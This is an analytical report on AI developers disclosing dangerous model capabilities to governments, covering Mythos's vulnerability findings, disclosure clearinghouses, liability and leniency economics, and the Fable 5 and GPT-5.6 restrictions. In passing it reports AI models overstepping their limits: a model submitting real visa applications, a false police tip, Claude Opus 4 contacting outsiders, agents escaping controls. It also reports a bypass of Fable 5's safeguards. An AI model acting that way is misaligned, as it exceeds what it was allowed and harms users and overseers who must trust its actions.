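Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, nearly all of them without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic told the software's maintainers about these flaws, and they fixed them. For many flaws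 that hadn't yet been fixed, it published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, so that it can prove later that it knew the details at the time without revealing them to attackers now.

By Anthropic's own counts in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 2 June, and the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It also acknowledged that checking and repairing flaws had become harder than finding them, and that people couldn't keep up.

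US intelligence agencies used the project too. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and attributed the claim to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA). Twelve days later an unnamed US official gave a more careful account in Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said that Anthropic and the agencies had tested the model together and that it had identified some vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. Siasat, an Indian news site, included this caveat in its version of the story.

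Those accounts differ greatly, because finding a weakness in a system is much easier than breaking in, evading detection and getting out again. Warner was passing on what someone else had told him, the official was anonymous, and both the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, so the narrower claim is safer to rely on. Even if only that claim is true, the government learned of weaknesses in its most sensitive systems from a controlled test, which is much better than learning of them from an intruder.

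Officials weren't always ready to use the help they were given. In June, two months after the announcement, agency technology leaders still lacked clear White House direction on how to get and use Mythos, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). The help also depended on the developer's wider relationship with the government. The NSA lost access to Mythos during the dispute over the June order, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems* (2026).

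Some agencies may also prefer to leave certain flaws unfixed. Intelligence services stockpile ways into foreign computers, and the flaws they rely on often exist in American networks too. When a developer tells the government that its model can find such flaws, it informs officials who want to exploit them as well as those who want to fix them.

### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

Anthropic had to work out for itself whom to brief and which defenders to recruit. Two years earlier, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) had proposed a standing office for this purpose. The proposal followed interviews with 66 experts in government, companies and research, and adapted an idea from cybersecurity, where people who discover a flaw often tell those who can fix it before they tell the public.

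Their system has three roles. "Finders", mostly developers but also outside testers and government evaluators, report a capability to a "coordinator", preferably an office inside the US government. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and passes it to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can act on it. Each type of danger has a lead agency, so a report on hacking would go to CISA.

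One of their scenarios closely resembles the Mythos case. A developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure, and reports this. CISA verifies the result and alerts the National Security Council while the developer tightens its security. Agencies and the developer then use the model to find and repair flaws. A year later an adversary builds a similar model and attacks, but achieves very little. In the Mythos case, Anthropic did much of the coordinating, and no one yet knows whether the outcome will be as good.

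A developer that reported to such an office would have one point of contact and a standard form, so it would not have to negotiate with each agency. It would also get expert help in judging the danger. The office would share the information only with those who need it, giving defenders time before attackers learn what is possible.

Protection is the most valuable benefit on offer. O'Brien and colleagues found that companies feared leaks of trade secrets and damage to their reputations. Even testing could be legally risky, since testers may face criminal penalties if a model derives nuclear secrets. The coordinator would therefore work with Congress and other agencies to ensure that companies didn't risk regulatory liability by sharing their results. The proposal's estimated cost is about $8 million a year for 15 staff, assuming they handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. That is nearly as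 much as the testing center's entire budget.

It is hard to say how far this protection should go. Hersman, who proposes a similar center for classified threats, wants firewalls to prevent the government from using shared threat data to punish companies. It seems reasonable for the government to promise not to fine a developer for what it reports. But promising not to restrict the model would defeat much of the purpose of notice, because a restriction is sometimes the right response. A restriction may cost the developer far more than a fine, so a clearinghouse could make telling safer but couldn't guarantee that it would have no unwelcome consequences.

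O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to make reporting mandatory, with a voluntary system as the fallback. When they wrote, an order from President Biden already required developers to report some test results to the Commerce Department. Trump rescinded it in January 2025, leaving only voluntary reporting, without the clearinghouse.

### Whether voluntary sharing will last

Egan and colleagues expected that voluntary sharing would not be enough once developers had more to lose from transparency. While dangerous capabilities were hypothetical, a developer risked little by promising to report them. A real dangerous capability may require costly safeguards or a delayed launch, with competitors close behind. Disclosure can also make a developer look worse than its rivals. Anthropic drew criticism in 2025 for disclosing that its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes tried to report users' misconduct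 to outsiders such as the police, and later tests showed that several other leading models did the same. One developer had reportedly received legal advice not to work with the government on assessments of chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because this could lead to liability and regulation.

The report recommended that the White House prepare a plan for compulsory sharing and testing in case the voluntary system failed, but it didn't call for immediate mandates.

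Formal participation has grown so far. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in 2026, joining OpenAI and Anthropic. Egan and colleagues had described Google's and xAI's dealings with the government as unclear, so their agreements count against any prediction that developers would drop out. xAI's agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company had already signed one under Biden.

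The agreements were also in place by May, before developers saw from the June order how damaging government attention could be. After the order, the government's September messages about trusted partners and OpenAI's submission of Astra suggest that developers were still giving officials access to models. They don't establish whether developers were also volunteering their own worst test results, which Egan and colleagues' argument would lead us to expect them to withhold first. Outsiders have little chance of finding out because the testing center no longer publishes its research.

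## Liability: lighter penalties for those who report

The legal advice that Egan and colleagues recount suggests that fear of liability can keep an AI developer from talking to officials. Governments have met the same reluctance in price-fixers, polluters and exporters, who usually know about their own violations before any official does. Governments often respond by giving a lighter penalty to a firm that reports its violation before an authority finds it.

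Almost all the evidence on lighter penalties for those who report comes from cases where someone broke the law, and most of what American officials did about reporting in the autumn of 2026 concerned incidents. A developer whose model turns out to have a dangerous capability has usually not broken a law or caused an incident, so the evidence applies only with some adjustment to telling governments about such capabilities.

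### How big the discount must be

The standard model comes from Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. A firm has broken a rule and the authority doesn't know. If the firm keeps quiet, the authority finds out with probability p and imposes the full penalty F, so silence costs the firm p × F on average. If the firm reports, it pays a reduced penalty r for certain. A firm that only wants to minimise its expected costs reports when

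r ≤ p × F

If the full penalty is $1 billion and the chance of detection is one in five, the expected penalty for staying silent, p × F, is $200 million. The authority can set the penalty for a firm that reports as high as $200 million and still get the report. At $250 million, the firm would rather stay silent and risk the full penalty.

An 80% discount doesn't encourage violations if r stays close to p × F. Suppose the firm could prevent the violation by spending $100 million on precautions. It expects a violation to cost $200 million whether it reports or not, so the precautions are worth buying. If the authority cut r to $50 million, the firm would do better to skip the precautions, break the rule and report itself.

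Kaplow and Shavell found that a well-chosen discount saves the authority money, because it doesn't have to investigate firms that have come forward. It also benefits firms that dislike risk, which would rather face a sure, moderate penalty than a small chance of a ruinous one.

In practice, firms face different chances of detection, but the authority usually offers them all the same terms. If r is $100 million, firms that put p at 10% or more will report and the others won't. The discount therefore attracts firms that already had good reason to fear discovery. For an AI developer, p depends on how easily someone could prove what it knew.

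A report can also trigger costs that the authority doesn't control, such as private lawsuits, investigations by other agencies or restrictions on the model. Call these C. The firm now reports only if

r + C ≤ p × F

If C is $300 million in our example, reporting costs at least $300 million and silence costs $200 million on average, so even full immunity (r = 0) doesn't make reporting cheaper than silence. Immunity starts to work only when p reaches 0.3, because the average cost of silence is then 0.3 × $1 billion, or $300 million.

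This is a little too pessimistic, because the firm would also face lawsuits if it kept quiet and the authority found out. Courts and the public may well treat the firm more harshly for concealing the problem. The table adds these costs to the full penalty of $1 billion.

| Further costs after a report | Further costs after discovery | Highest penalty that still gets a report at p = 0.2 | Chance of detection at which full immunity works |
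|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $200 million | Any |
| $300 million | None | No penalty is low enough | 30% |
| $300 million | $300 million | No penalty is low enough | 23% |
| $300 million | $600 million | $20 million | 19% |

When C is high, immunity is also less generous than it looks. At p = 0.3, a firm with full immunity still pays $300 million in other costs, which equals the average cost of staying silent, so it has as much reason as before to avoid the violation. An authority that worries about rewarding carelessness should therefore consider all the costs a firm pays after reporting, not just the fine.

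### What a written notice can prove

Suppose a developer writes to the government in March that its model can break into the control systems of power stations. In May, somebody uses the model to do this, and the victims sue for negligence. They have to show, among other things, that the developer could have foreseen the harm and failed to take reasonable care. The March letter is strong evidence of the first. If the developer told investors in April that the model posed no serious cyber risk, the letter could also support a fraud claim, because it suggests that the developer knew this was false.

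Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes the same difficulty with incident reports. A candid report may explain what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. That helps people prevent the next incident, but it also helps a plaintiff or prosecutor show what the company knew and when.

The letter may give plaintiffs less new evidence than a developer's lawyers might fear, because American plaintiffs can usually demand relevant test logs, internal messages and minutes once a lawsuit is under way. But the letter puts the most damaging facts in one clear document, and the developer no longer controls who reads it. If the developer includes its lawyers' confidential analysis, it may also lose the right to keep that analysis from private plaintiffs. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question have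 refused to let a company waive that right for the government alone.

Staying silent also carries legal risk. Under American product liability law, manufacturers generally have to warn about dangers they knew of or should have known of. Courts haven't settled how far this duty applies to AI models, and it is mainly a duty to warn users, so telling the government wouldn't necessarily satisfy it. But a developer that warned nobody would be in a worse position than one that at least told officials who could protect potential victims.

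A developer also cannot always escape liability by avoiding knowledge of a danger. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The law then treats the defendant much as if it knew. Negligence requires even less, only that a reasonable developer would have found out. If someone can prove that a developer cancelled a test because it feared the result, that developer may therefore be no safer in court than one that ran the test.

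Notice can raise or lower a developer's expected liability, depending on how much harm it prevents. In a hypothetical case, a developer sees a 10% chance that its model will cause $2 billion in harm and, if it does, a 30% chance that the victims will win in court. The developer's expected liability is 0.1 × 0.3 × $2 billion, or $60 million.

Now suppose the developer warns the government, and officials use the warning to cut the chance of harm to 6%. The warning also makes the victims' case easier to prove, so their chance of winning rises to 60%. Expected liability is now 0.06 × 0.6 × $2 billion, or $72 million. The warning has prevented two fifths of the expected harm, but the developer is $12 million worse off. If officials had cut the chance of harm to 4%, expected liability would have fallen to $48 million, which is $12 million less than if the developer had kept silent.

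Reporting a danger to the government won't necessarily raise the victims' chance of winning, since a jury might see a prompt warning as evidence of care. The warning helps the developer's defence if the developer then delays the release and strengthens the safeguards, but it is very damaging if the developer releases the model with no new safeguards.

### From warnings to leniency in autumn 2026

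On 10 March 2026, before that year's AI incidents became public, the Justice Department adopted a single policy on self-reporting for nearly all corporate crime except antitrust cases. According to *DOJ’s First‑Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily discloses misconduct, cooperates and fixes the problem in good time, unless there are aggravating circumstances. In the model, this brings the criminal part of r close to zero.

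At first, officials took a harder line on AI. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real one. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic published a report the next day on this and other unintended actions by its models.

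That day, the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a White House AI task force that Trump had formed at the end of September, declared that developers had to disclose such incidents and remedy the harm. Aydogan (2026), citing Axios in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reported that the task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The task force named no penalty or means of enforcement in its statement, so a developer comparing r with p × F would have had to guess at F.

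Another of the incidents shows why officials were impatient about timing. In July, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and that the police complained of a delay of about two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. A rule that only punished developers for failing to report what they knew would have shortened the delay by a week or two at most, and would have given them no reason to look harder for such incidents.

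Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the SI Force's leaders warned AI companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification". At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a system through which developers would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, in which users use prompts to get around a model's safeguards. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

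The next day, NIST and the two security agencies issued voluntary incident practices that worsen the problem of evidence. They advise developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did and write reports on root causes. The practices also include channels for reporting close calls, in which a model nearly escaped its controls. A developer that follows this advice will be better at preventing incidents, but its files will also be more useful to anyone who sues it.

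A firm that reports late can still avoid prosecution under the Justice Department's policy, as a case unrelated to AI showed on 27 October. Extreme Networks, which makes networking equipment, had filled 11 orders from a Russian weapons manufacturer without the required licence. Prosecutors decided that its disclosure wasn't timely but gave it credit for cooperating and fixing the problem, according to Diaz Trade Law's *DOJ’s First “Near-Miss” NPA* (2026). The company avoided prosecution under an agreement that included a criminal penalty of about $976,000.

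Under the policy, a report that just fails to qualify for full credit is a "near miss". An earlier version, summarised in Simpson Thacher's *DOJ Criminal Division Unveils New Guidance on Self Reporting and Enforcement Priorities* (2025), gave firms 75% off the low end of the fine range for a near miss. If we treat that low end as F and ignore other costs, r is a quarter of F, and a firm should report late whenever it thinks the chance of discovery is at least 25%. Partial credit gives a firm that has already missed the deadline a reason to report, but it also makes the deadline somewhat less urgent.

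The Treasury office that enforces sanctions assessed Extreme Networks' disclosure differently, counting it as voluntary but judging the violations egregious. The Justice Department cannot bind other federal agencies, states or foreign regulators, as the legal blog Subject to Inquiry (2025) pointed out about the earlier policy. An AI developer that confesses to prosecutors may therefore still have to deal with California, the Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission, so prosecutors can reduce r but have no control over much of C.

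On 12 November the SI Force turned to incentives, and press accounts disagree about whom it wanted to help. Bloomberg, citing an unnamed official, reported that the task force wanted AI companies to report serious security incidents. Shorouk News' Arabic version, *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, reported that the task force asked agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension. The unnamed official said those at the meeting thought the old standards for regulatory action might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information.

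A Reuters report carried by CNA, citing an administration spokesperson, described two separate efforts. Michael was working on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. The legal relief was for critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, so that they would report weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, likewise wrote that the task force wanted regulators to spare companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. He quoted the argument that organisations had "reasonable protections in place" a short time ago.

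That argument makes much more sense for a hospital whose security has suddenly become inadequate than for the developer of the model that broke in. Since Reuters also had an official statement to work from, the relief was most likely meant for companies under attack. A developer might benefit if its own systems were attacked, but would be unwise to count on relief for an attack by its own agents. Either way, the recommendation was about incidents and gave developers no protection for disclosing a capability.

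The Justice Department had meanwhile set up its own SI task force, separate from the White House's, to coordinate its AI cases. The National Law Review reported that the department announced the task force on 5 November and asked it to write guidance on judging companies' compliance. The Department of Justice (2026) issued that guidance on 3 December. Prosecutors will use it to evaluate the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use advanced AI.

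*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the US Department of Justice's memo creates no new legal obligations. Prosecutors may give a company credit for a serious compliance programme even if it fails to prevent misconduct. If the company detects a problem early enough to fix it and report itself, prosecutors can treat this as strong evidence that the programme was working. Unplanned behaviour by an AI system doesn't create criminal liability by itself. Prosecutors will look at whether the company wilfully took part or was wilfully blind.

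The guidance gives developers a reason to look for problems, because it counts detection in their favour and deliberate ignorance against them. But it applies when prosecutors are already considering whether somebody committed a crime. A developer that merely discovers that its model is good at designing pathogens has no misconduct to report, and so no penalty for prosecutors to reduce.

### Evidence from cartels and polluters

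Price-fixing cartels provide the best-known evidence that leniency works. In August 1993 the US Justice Department began guaranteeing immunity to the first member of a cartel to confess before an investigation had started. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) studied the cartel cases the department brought between 1985 and 2005.

Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so Miller inferred leniency's effects from the timing of discoveries. If leniency helps the authorities find cartels, discoveries should jump as soon as it begins. If it also deters firms from forming new ones, discoveries should later fall below their old level, because there are fewer cartels to find. Miller found both changes, and estimated that the detection rate rose by about 62% and the formation rate fell by about 59%. These estimates depend on his model and on a single policy change, so other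 changes in enforcement during those years could account for part of the effect.

Leniency is powerful against cartels because several firms share the secret and only the first to confess gets full immunity, so each has to worry that another will confess first. A developer that discovers a capability in its own laboratory has no co-conspirators, but its rivals may soon find the same one, as Anthropic expected with Mythos. If one developer reported the capability, officials might ask the others why they hadn't. A government could strengthen this pressure by giving some advantage to the first developer to report.

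Pollution is a closer comparison in one respect, because a factory usually breaks environmental rules alone. Since 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered to waive the punitive part of its fines for firms that find a violation themselves, disclose it quickly (now within 21 days) and correct it. The agency can still collect any money the firm saved by breaking the rule, and violations that cause serious harm don't qualify.

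Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared the violations firms reported under this policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations were typically minor, more likely to involve paperwork failures and less likely to involve actual emissions. That fits the model if C is small for minor violations but large for something like a toxic leak, where confessing invites lawsuits from the neighbours.

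Toffel and Short (2011) viewed the same policy more favourably in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*. They found that the EPA shifted enforcement away from facilities that had reported themselves, and that these facilities went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. So even a report about paperwork can identify a firm that is policing itself properly. Their earlier study, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently been inspected or faced other enforcement, so leniency seems to work best when firms believe regulators are watching them.

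The studies of polluters suggest that lighter penalties would lead AI developers to report many small incidents, which would help officials see which developers take reporting seriously. But the studies give little reason to expect that lighter penalties alone would lead developers to report the most alarming news. The developers' behaviour in 2026 supports the same conclusion. According to the Reuters report, OpenAI and other companies often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

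### When there is no violation to forgive

All these programmes offer to reduce a penalty, but there is hardly any penalty for having a dangerous capability. The closest is the fine for breaking a notification clause in California's SB 53, which is capped at $1 million per violation. A developer that expects giving notice to cost it $300 million won't do so to avoid a $1 million fine, even if it is certain to be found out.

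Developers do sometimes tell officials about capabilities anyway. On 2 December the White House cyber office, the NSA and CISA said that American developers had recently disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography in current use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies assessed the matter with the companies and saw no immediate, widespread threat. The agencies didn't name the affected systems. This fully counts as notice of a capability, and fear of a fine seems unlikely to explain it. A weakness in cryptography threatens the developers' own systems too, which gives them an unusually strong reason to want it fixed.

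For capabilities, then, the useful legal question is how to reduce C. One answer is a safe harbour, a legal rule that shields a firm from some penalties if it meets stated conditions, such as prompt reporting. Unlike a prosecutor's policy, a safe harbour set by statute can bind courts and other agencies.

The United States already has a similar protection for reporting cyber threats. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from liability when they share certain threat information, and limits regulators' use of that information against them. The Act covers details of software flaws, so it may protect a developer that shares flaws its model has found, but it probably doesn't cover a report that the model is very good at finding them. The Act was due to expire in December 2026.

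How much a safe harbour should protect depends on what developers have to report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they report evidence of dangerous capabilities, the results of safety tests, incidents including near misses, and safety procedures that failed or were never adopted. Protecting reports of dangerous capabilities is easy to defend, because a developer isn't careless for finding out what its model can do, and a safe harbour would reward it for testing. But a developer that reports missing safeguards may be admitting negligence. Blanket immunity would then encourage developers to skip precautions, as the firm did in the example above when r was $50 million.

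Kolt and colleagues also propose an incentive that doesn't reduce the penalties for violations. Under their principle of reciprocity, only developers that contribute safety information receive it from others. If the information a developer receives is worth $50 million to it, this offsets $50 million of C. Rivals also see part of what the developer reports, though Kolt and colleagues would reserve commercially sensitive details about development for the government.

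A narrower safe harbour could keep the notice out of evidence but let victims prove the underlying facts in other ways. American courts already treat repairs similarly. If a landlord fixes a broken step after somebody falls, the injured person generally can't use the repair to prove negligence, but can still prove that the step was broken. Victims of an AI attack could likewise demand the developer's test logs and question its engineers, but couldn't use its letter to the government to prove negligence. The letter should still be admissible to prove fraud, in case the developer told investors something different from what it told officials.

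In the earlier example, notifying the government reduced the chance of harm from 10% to 6% but doubled the victims' chance of winning. If the rule kept their chance of winning at 30%, giving notice would cut the developer's expected liability from $60 million to $36 million. Victims would lose some help in proving their case, but fewer people would be harmed. Officials could still act on the letter, including by restricting the model.

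## Fear of restrictions and government takeover

Officials have good reason to promise leniency to developers that disclose dangerous capabilities. Once a developer discloses one, however, officials may have a better reason to restrict the model than to keep their promise. A developer that foresees this may keep quiet.

### Why the promise is hard to believe

Suppose a developer finds a dangerous capability in a model it is about to sell. It can tell the government or stay silent. If the developer tells the government, the government can leave the model alone and use the warning only to strengthen defences, or it can restrict the model. The table gives each side's payoffs in invented units.

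| What happens | Developer | Government |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tells and the government leaves the model alone | 110 | 60 |
| The developer tells and the government restricts the model | 40 | 80 |
| The developer stays silent | 80 | 10 |

Selling the model freely is worth 100 to the developer, and telling the government about the dangerous capability adds 10 in goodwill and help with defence. A developer that stays silent keeps its 100 unless somebody discovers the capability, in which case it gets nothing. If the chance of discovery is one in five, silence is worth 80 on average.

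Once the government knows about the capability, it gets 80 from restricting the model and 60 from leaving it alone, so it restricts. The developer expects this and stays silent, because it gets 80 from silence and 40 from telling. That leaves the government with 10. Both sides would have done better if the developer had told the government and the government had left the model alone. The government would gladly promise to do so, but once it knew about the capability, it would do better by breaking the promise. Economists call this a commitment problem.

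The government doesn't have to promise that it will never restrict anything. If it restricts with probability x after hearing of a capability, telling is worth 110 − 70x to the developer on average. This is at least 80 when x is at most 3/7, or about 43%.

But this average is only useful to a developer that doesn't know how its model compares with others. Suppose officials restrict the most dangerous 40% of the models they hear about. A developer that has tested its model well can probably guess whether the model is in that 40%. If it is, the developer expects a payoff of 40 from telling the government, so it stays silent. The government then hears about the milder capabilities and misses the worst ones.

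If the chance of discovery is p, silence is worth 100(1 − p), which falls below 40 once p exceeds 60%. Beyond that point, the developer discloses the capability even if the government is certain to restrict the model.

Governments also deal with the same few developers repeatedly. In the example, a government that breaks its promise gains 20 once, but if developers then stop reporting dangerous capabilities, it loses 50 on every later one. If it values each future case at 80% of the one before, those losses add up to 200. So it would keep its promise when breaking it would gain only 20, but would break it to impose a restriction that prevents a disaster with losses of 500. A developer with an extremely dangerous model therefore has the least reason to trust the promise.

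This reasoning also treats the government as a single decision-maker, but the officials who would go without future warnings may not be the ones who decide on a restriction.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the US government, the British institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that nobody had objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

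Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day and stressed that other companies' models worried him too.

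The next day, according to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic didn't comply. At 5:21 p.m. it received a Commerce Department order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using the models. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it shut both models down for everyone that evening.

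The argument over the bypass was about whether Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the model to find and exploit software flaws. Officials had known since April that models of this class could do this, and nobody reported an attack.

Anthropic maintained that they did. The order gave no details of the security concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence of what it considered a narrow bypass. It later tested the technique on older and weaker models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that in one case Fable had written code to demonstrate how to exploit a flaw, and that all eight other models tested could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic had shared Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the findings.

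Officials described Anthropic as unwilling to listen. A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and several sources said the government had told Anthropic that Fable would be the first test of the June executive order. Another official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. People close to Anthropic denied that it had ever refused to fix anything.

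Both sides agree that Anthropic knew somebody might find a bypass. The company wrote at launch that probably no developer could achieve perfect resistance. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official held this knowledge against Anthropic because it had released the model anyway. A developer could reasonably conclude that admitting a weakness beforehand gives officials something to use against it later.

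Another disclosure may have hurt Anthropic more. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations for access to the earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company at the government's request, but the Post reported that the longer list had damaged trust and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. If so, officials were already considering controls when Amazon's report gave them a reason to act.

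Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable became available again the next day.

In exchange, Anthropic committed to duties it had previously performed by choice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to detect and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), he could reimpose the controls if the company fell short. Anthropic's own list of commitments included early access for government testers to models that advance dangerous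 capabilities, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. Its reports on misuse mostly describe incidents, while early access gives officials notice of capabilities. Silence about either is now much riskier for Anthropic, because officials who caught it hiding something could take its products off the market again.

Staying silent about Fable might not have helped Anthropic in June. The government would probably have heard of the bypass anyway, because Amazon's researchers tested the model themselves and at least five other companies also called officials. But officials had learned from Anthropic's warnings about Mythos since April to treat a bypass as an emergency, and a developer that had played down the same capability might have caused less alarm. However, the government had tested the model before launch and raised no objection, and still restricted it three days later.

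### GPT-5.6

OpenAI was already talking to the White House about its next model when Anthropic shut Fable down. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said officials had previewed GPT-5.6's capabilities. Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit the release to a small group of government-approved partners. The source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Axios described the request as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

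OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a limited preview. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, put the initial number of partners at 20. The Information reported a memo in which Sam Altman told employees that the government was "approving access customer by customer". In its public announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were participating. Altman publicly accepted the testing but not the control over sales. "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," he wrote on X, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral.

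OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model did not reach "Critical", the highest cyber threshold in the company's safety framework. The strongest version found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete working attack by itself. A developer may therefore be wrong to expect officials to act only when a model crosses the developer's own top threshold.

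While customers waited, CAISI tested the model and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given its "green light". A White House official objected to the term, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions belonged entirely to the companies. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talking with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

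Here the evidence concerns a capability, and notice clearly came before the restriction. That fits the game, in which a government that learns of a danger acts on it. But OpenAI lost much less than the game's payoff for restriction implied, since it gave up about two weeks of public sales and kept its partners. Silence could have been worse for OpenAI, because customers and rivals would have seen what GPT-5.6 could do within days of a public launch, and the government had just shown that it was prepared to pull a model from the market. OpenAI called the limited preview the strongest path to a broad release.

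OpenAI may have done better because it cooperated sooner, but the cases differ in too many ways to establish this. Officials reached OpenAI before its launch and Anthropic afterwards, when a restriction meant recalling a product that people were using. OpenAI had also watched the Fable shutdown and knew what might happen if it refused. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court.

A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the June order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said it was hard to tell whether officials were acting on safety concerns or trying to crush a company they disliked. The request to OpenAI is some evidence that capability mattered, because the administration also restricted a company it was on good terms with. But the request doesn't explain why one company got a negotiation and the other a 90-minute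 deadline.

Researchers cannot isolate the effect of notifying the government because they have no pair of similar models whose developers were on similar terms with the government but only one of whom notified it.

### Kinds of takeover

Developers may also fear that the government will take control of their companies. The United States hasn't nationalised a frontier AI developer, but it has several ways to gain some of the same control without owning the company.

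One form of government control is a compulsory order, which leaves a company's owners in place but requires or forbids certain actions. The June export controls were such an order. The Defense Production Act of 1950 also allows them, and presidents have used it to make companies put defence contracts ahead of other work. In February 2026 Dario Amodei said that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Act to force Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of its models.

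The government can also use its position as a customer to pressure a developer, by refusing to buy from it and stopping government suppliers from buying from it. And it can control a company informally by making requests that the company doesn't feel free to refuse. OpenAI's preview was legally voluntary, yet officials had a say over each customer.

These milder forms may be worse for investors in one respect. If the government seized a company, the Constitution would require it to pay fair compensation. The government usually owes nothing when it restricts a product, cancels contracts or makes a request.

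### The supply-chain-risk designation

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how procurement pressure works. It began when the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It did not involve an incident or a developer telling the government about a capability. The Pentagon announced a supply-chain-risk label for Anthropic on 27 February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026). Herrera and Nolan note that the government had never before applied the label to an American business.

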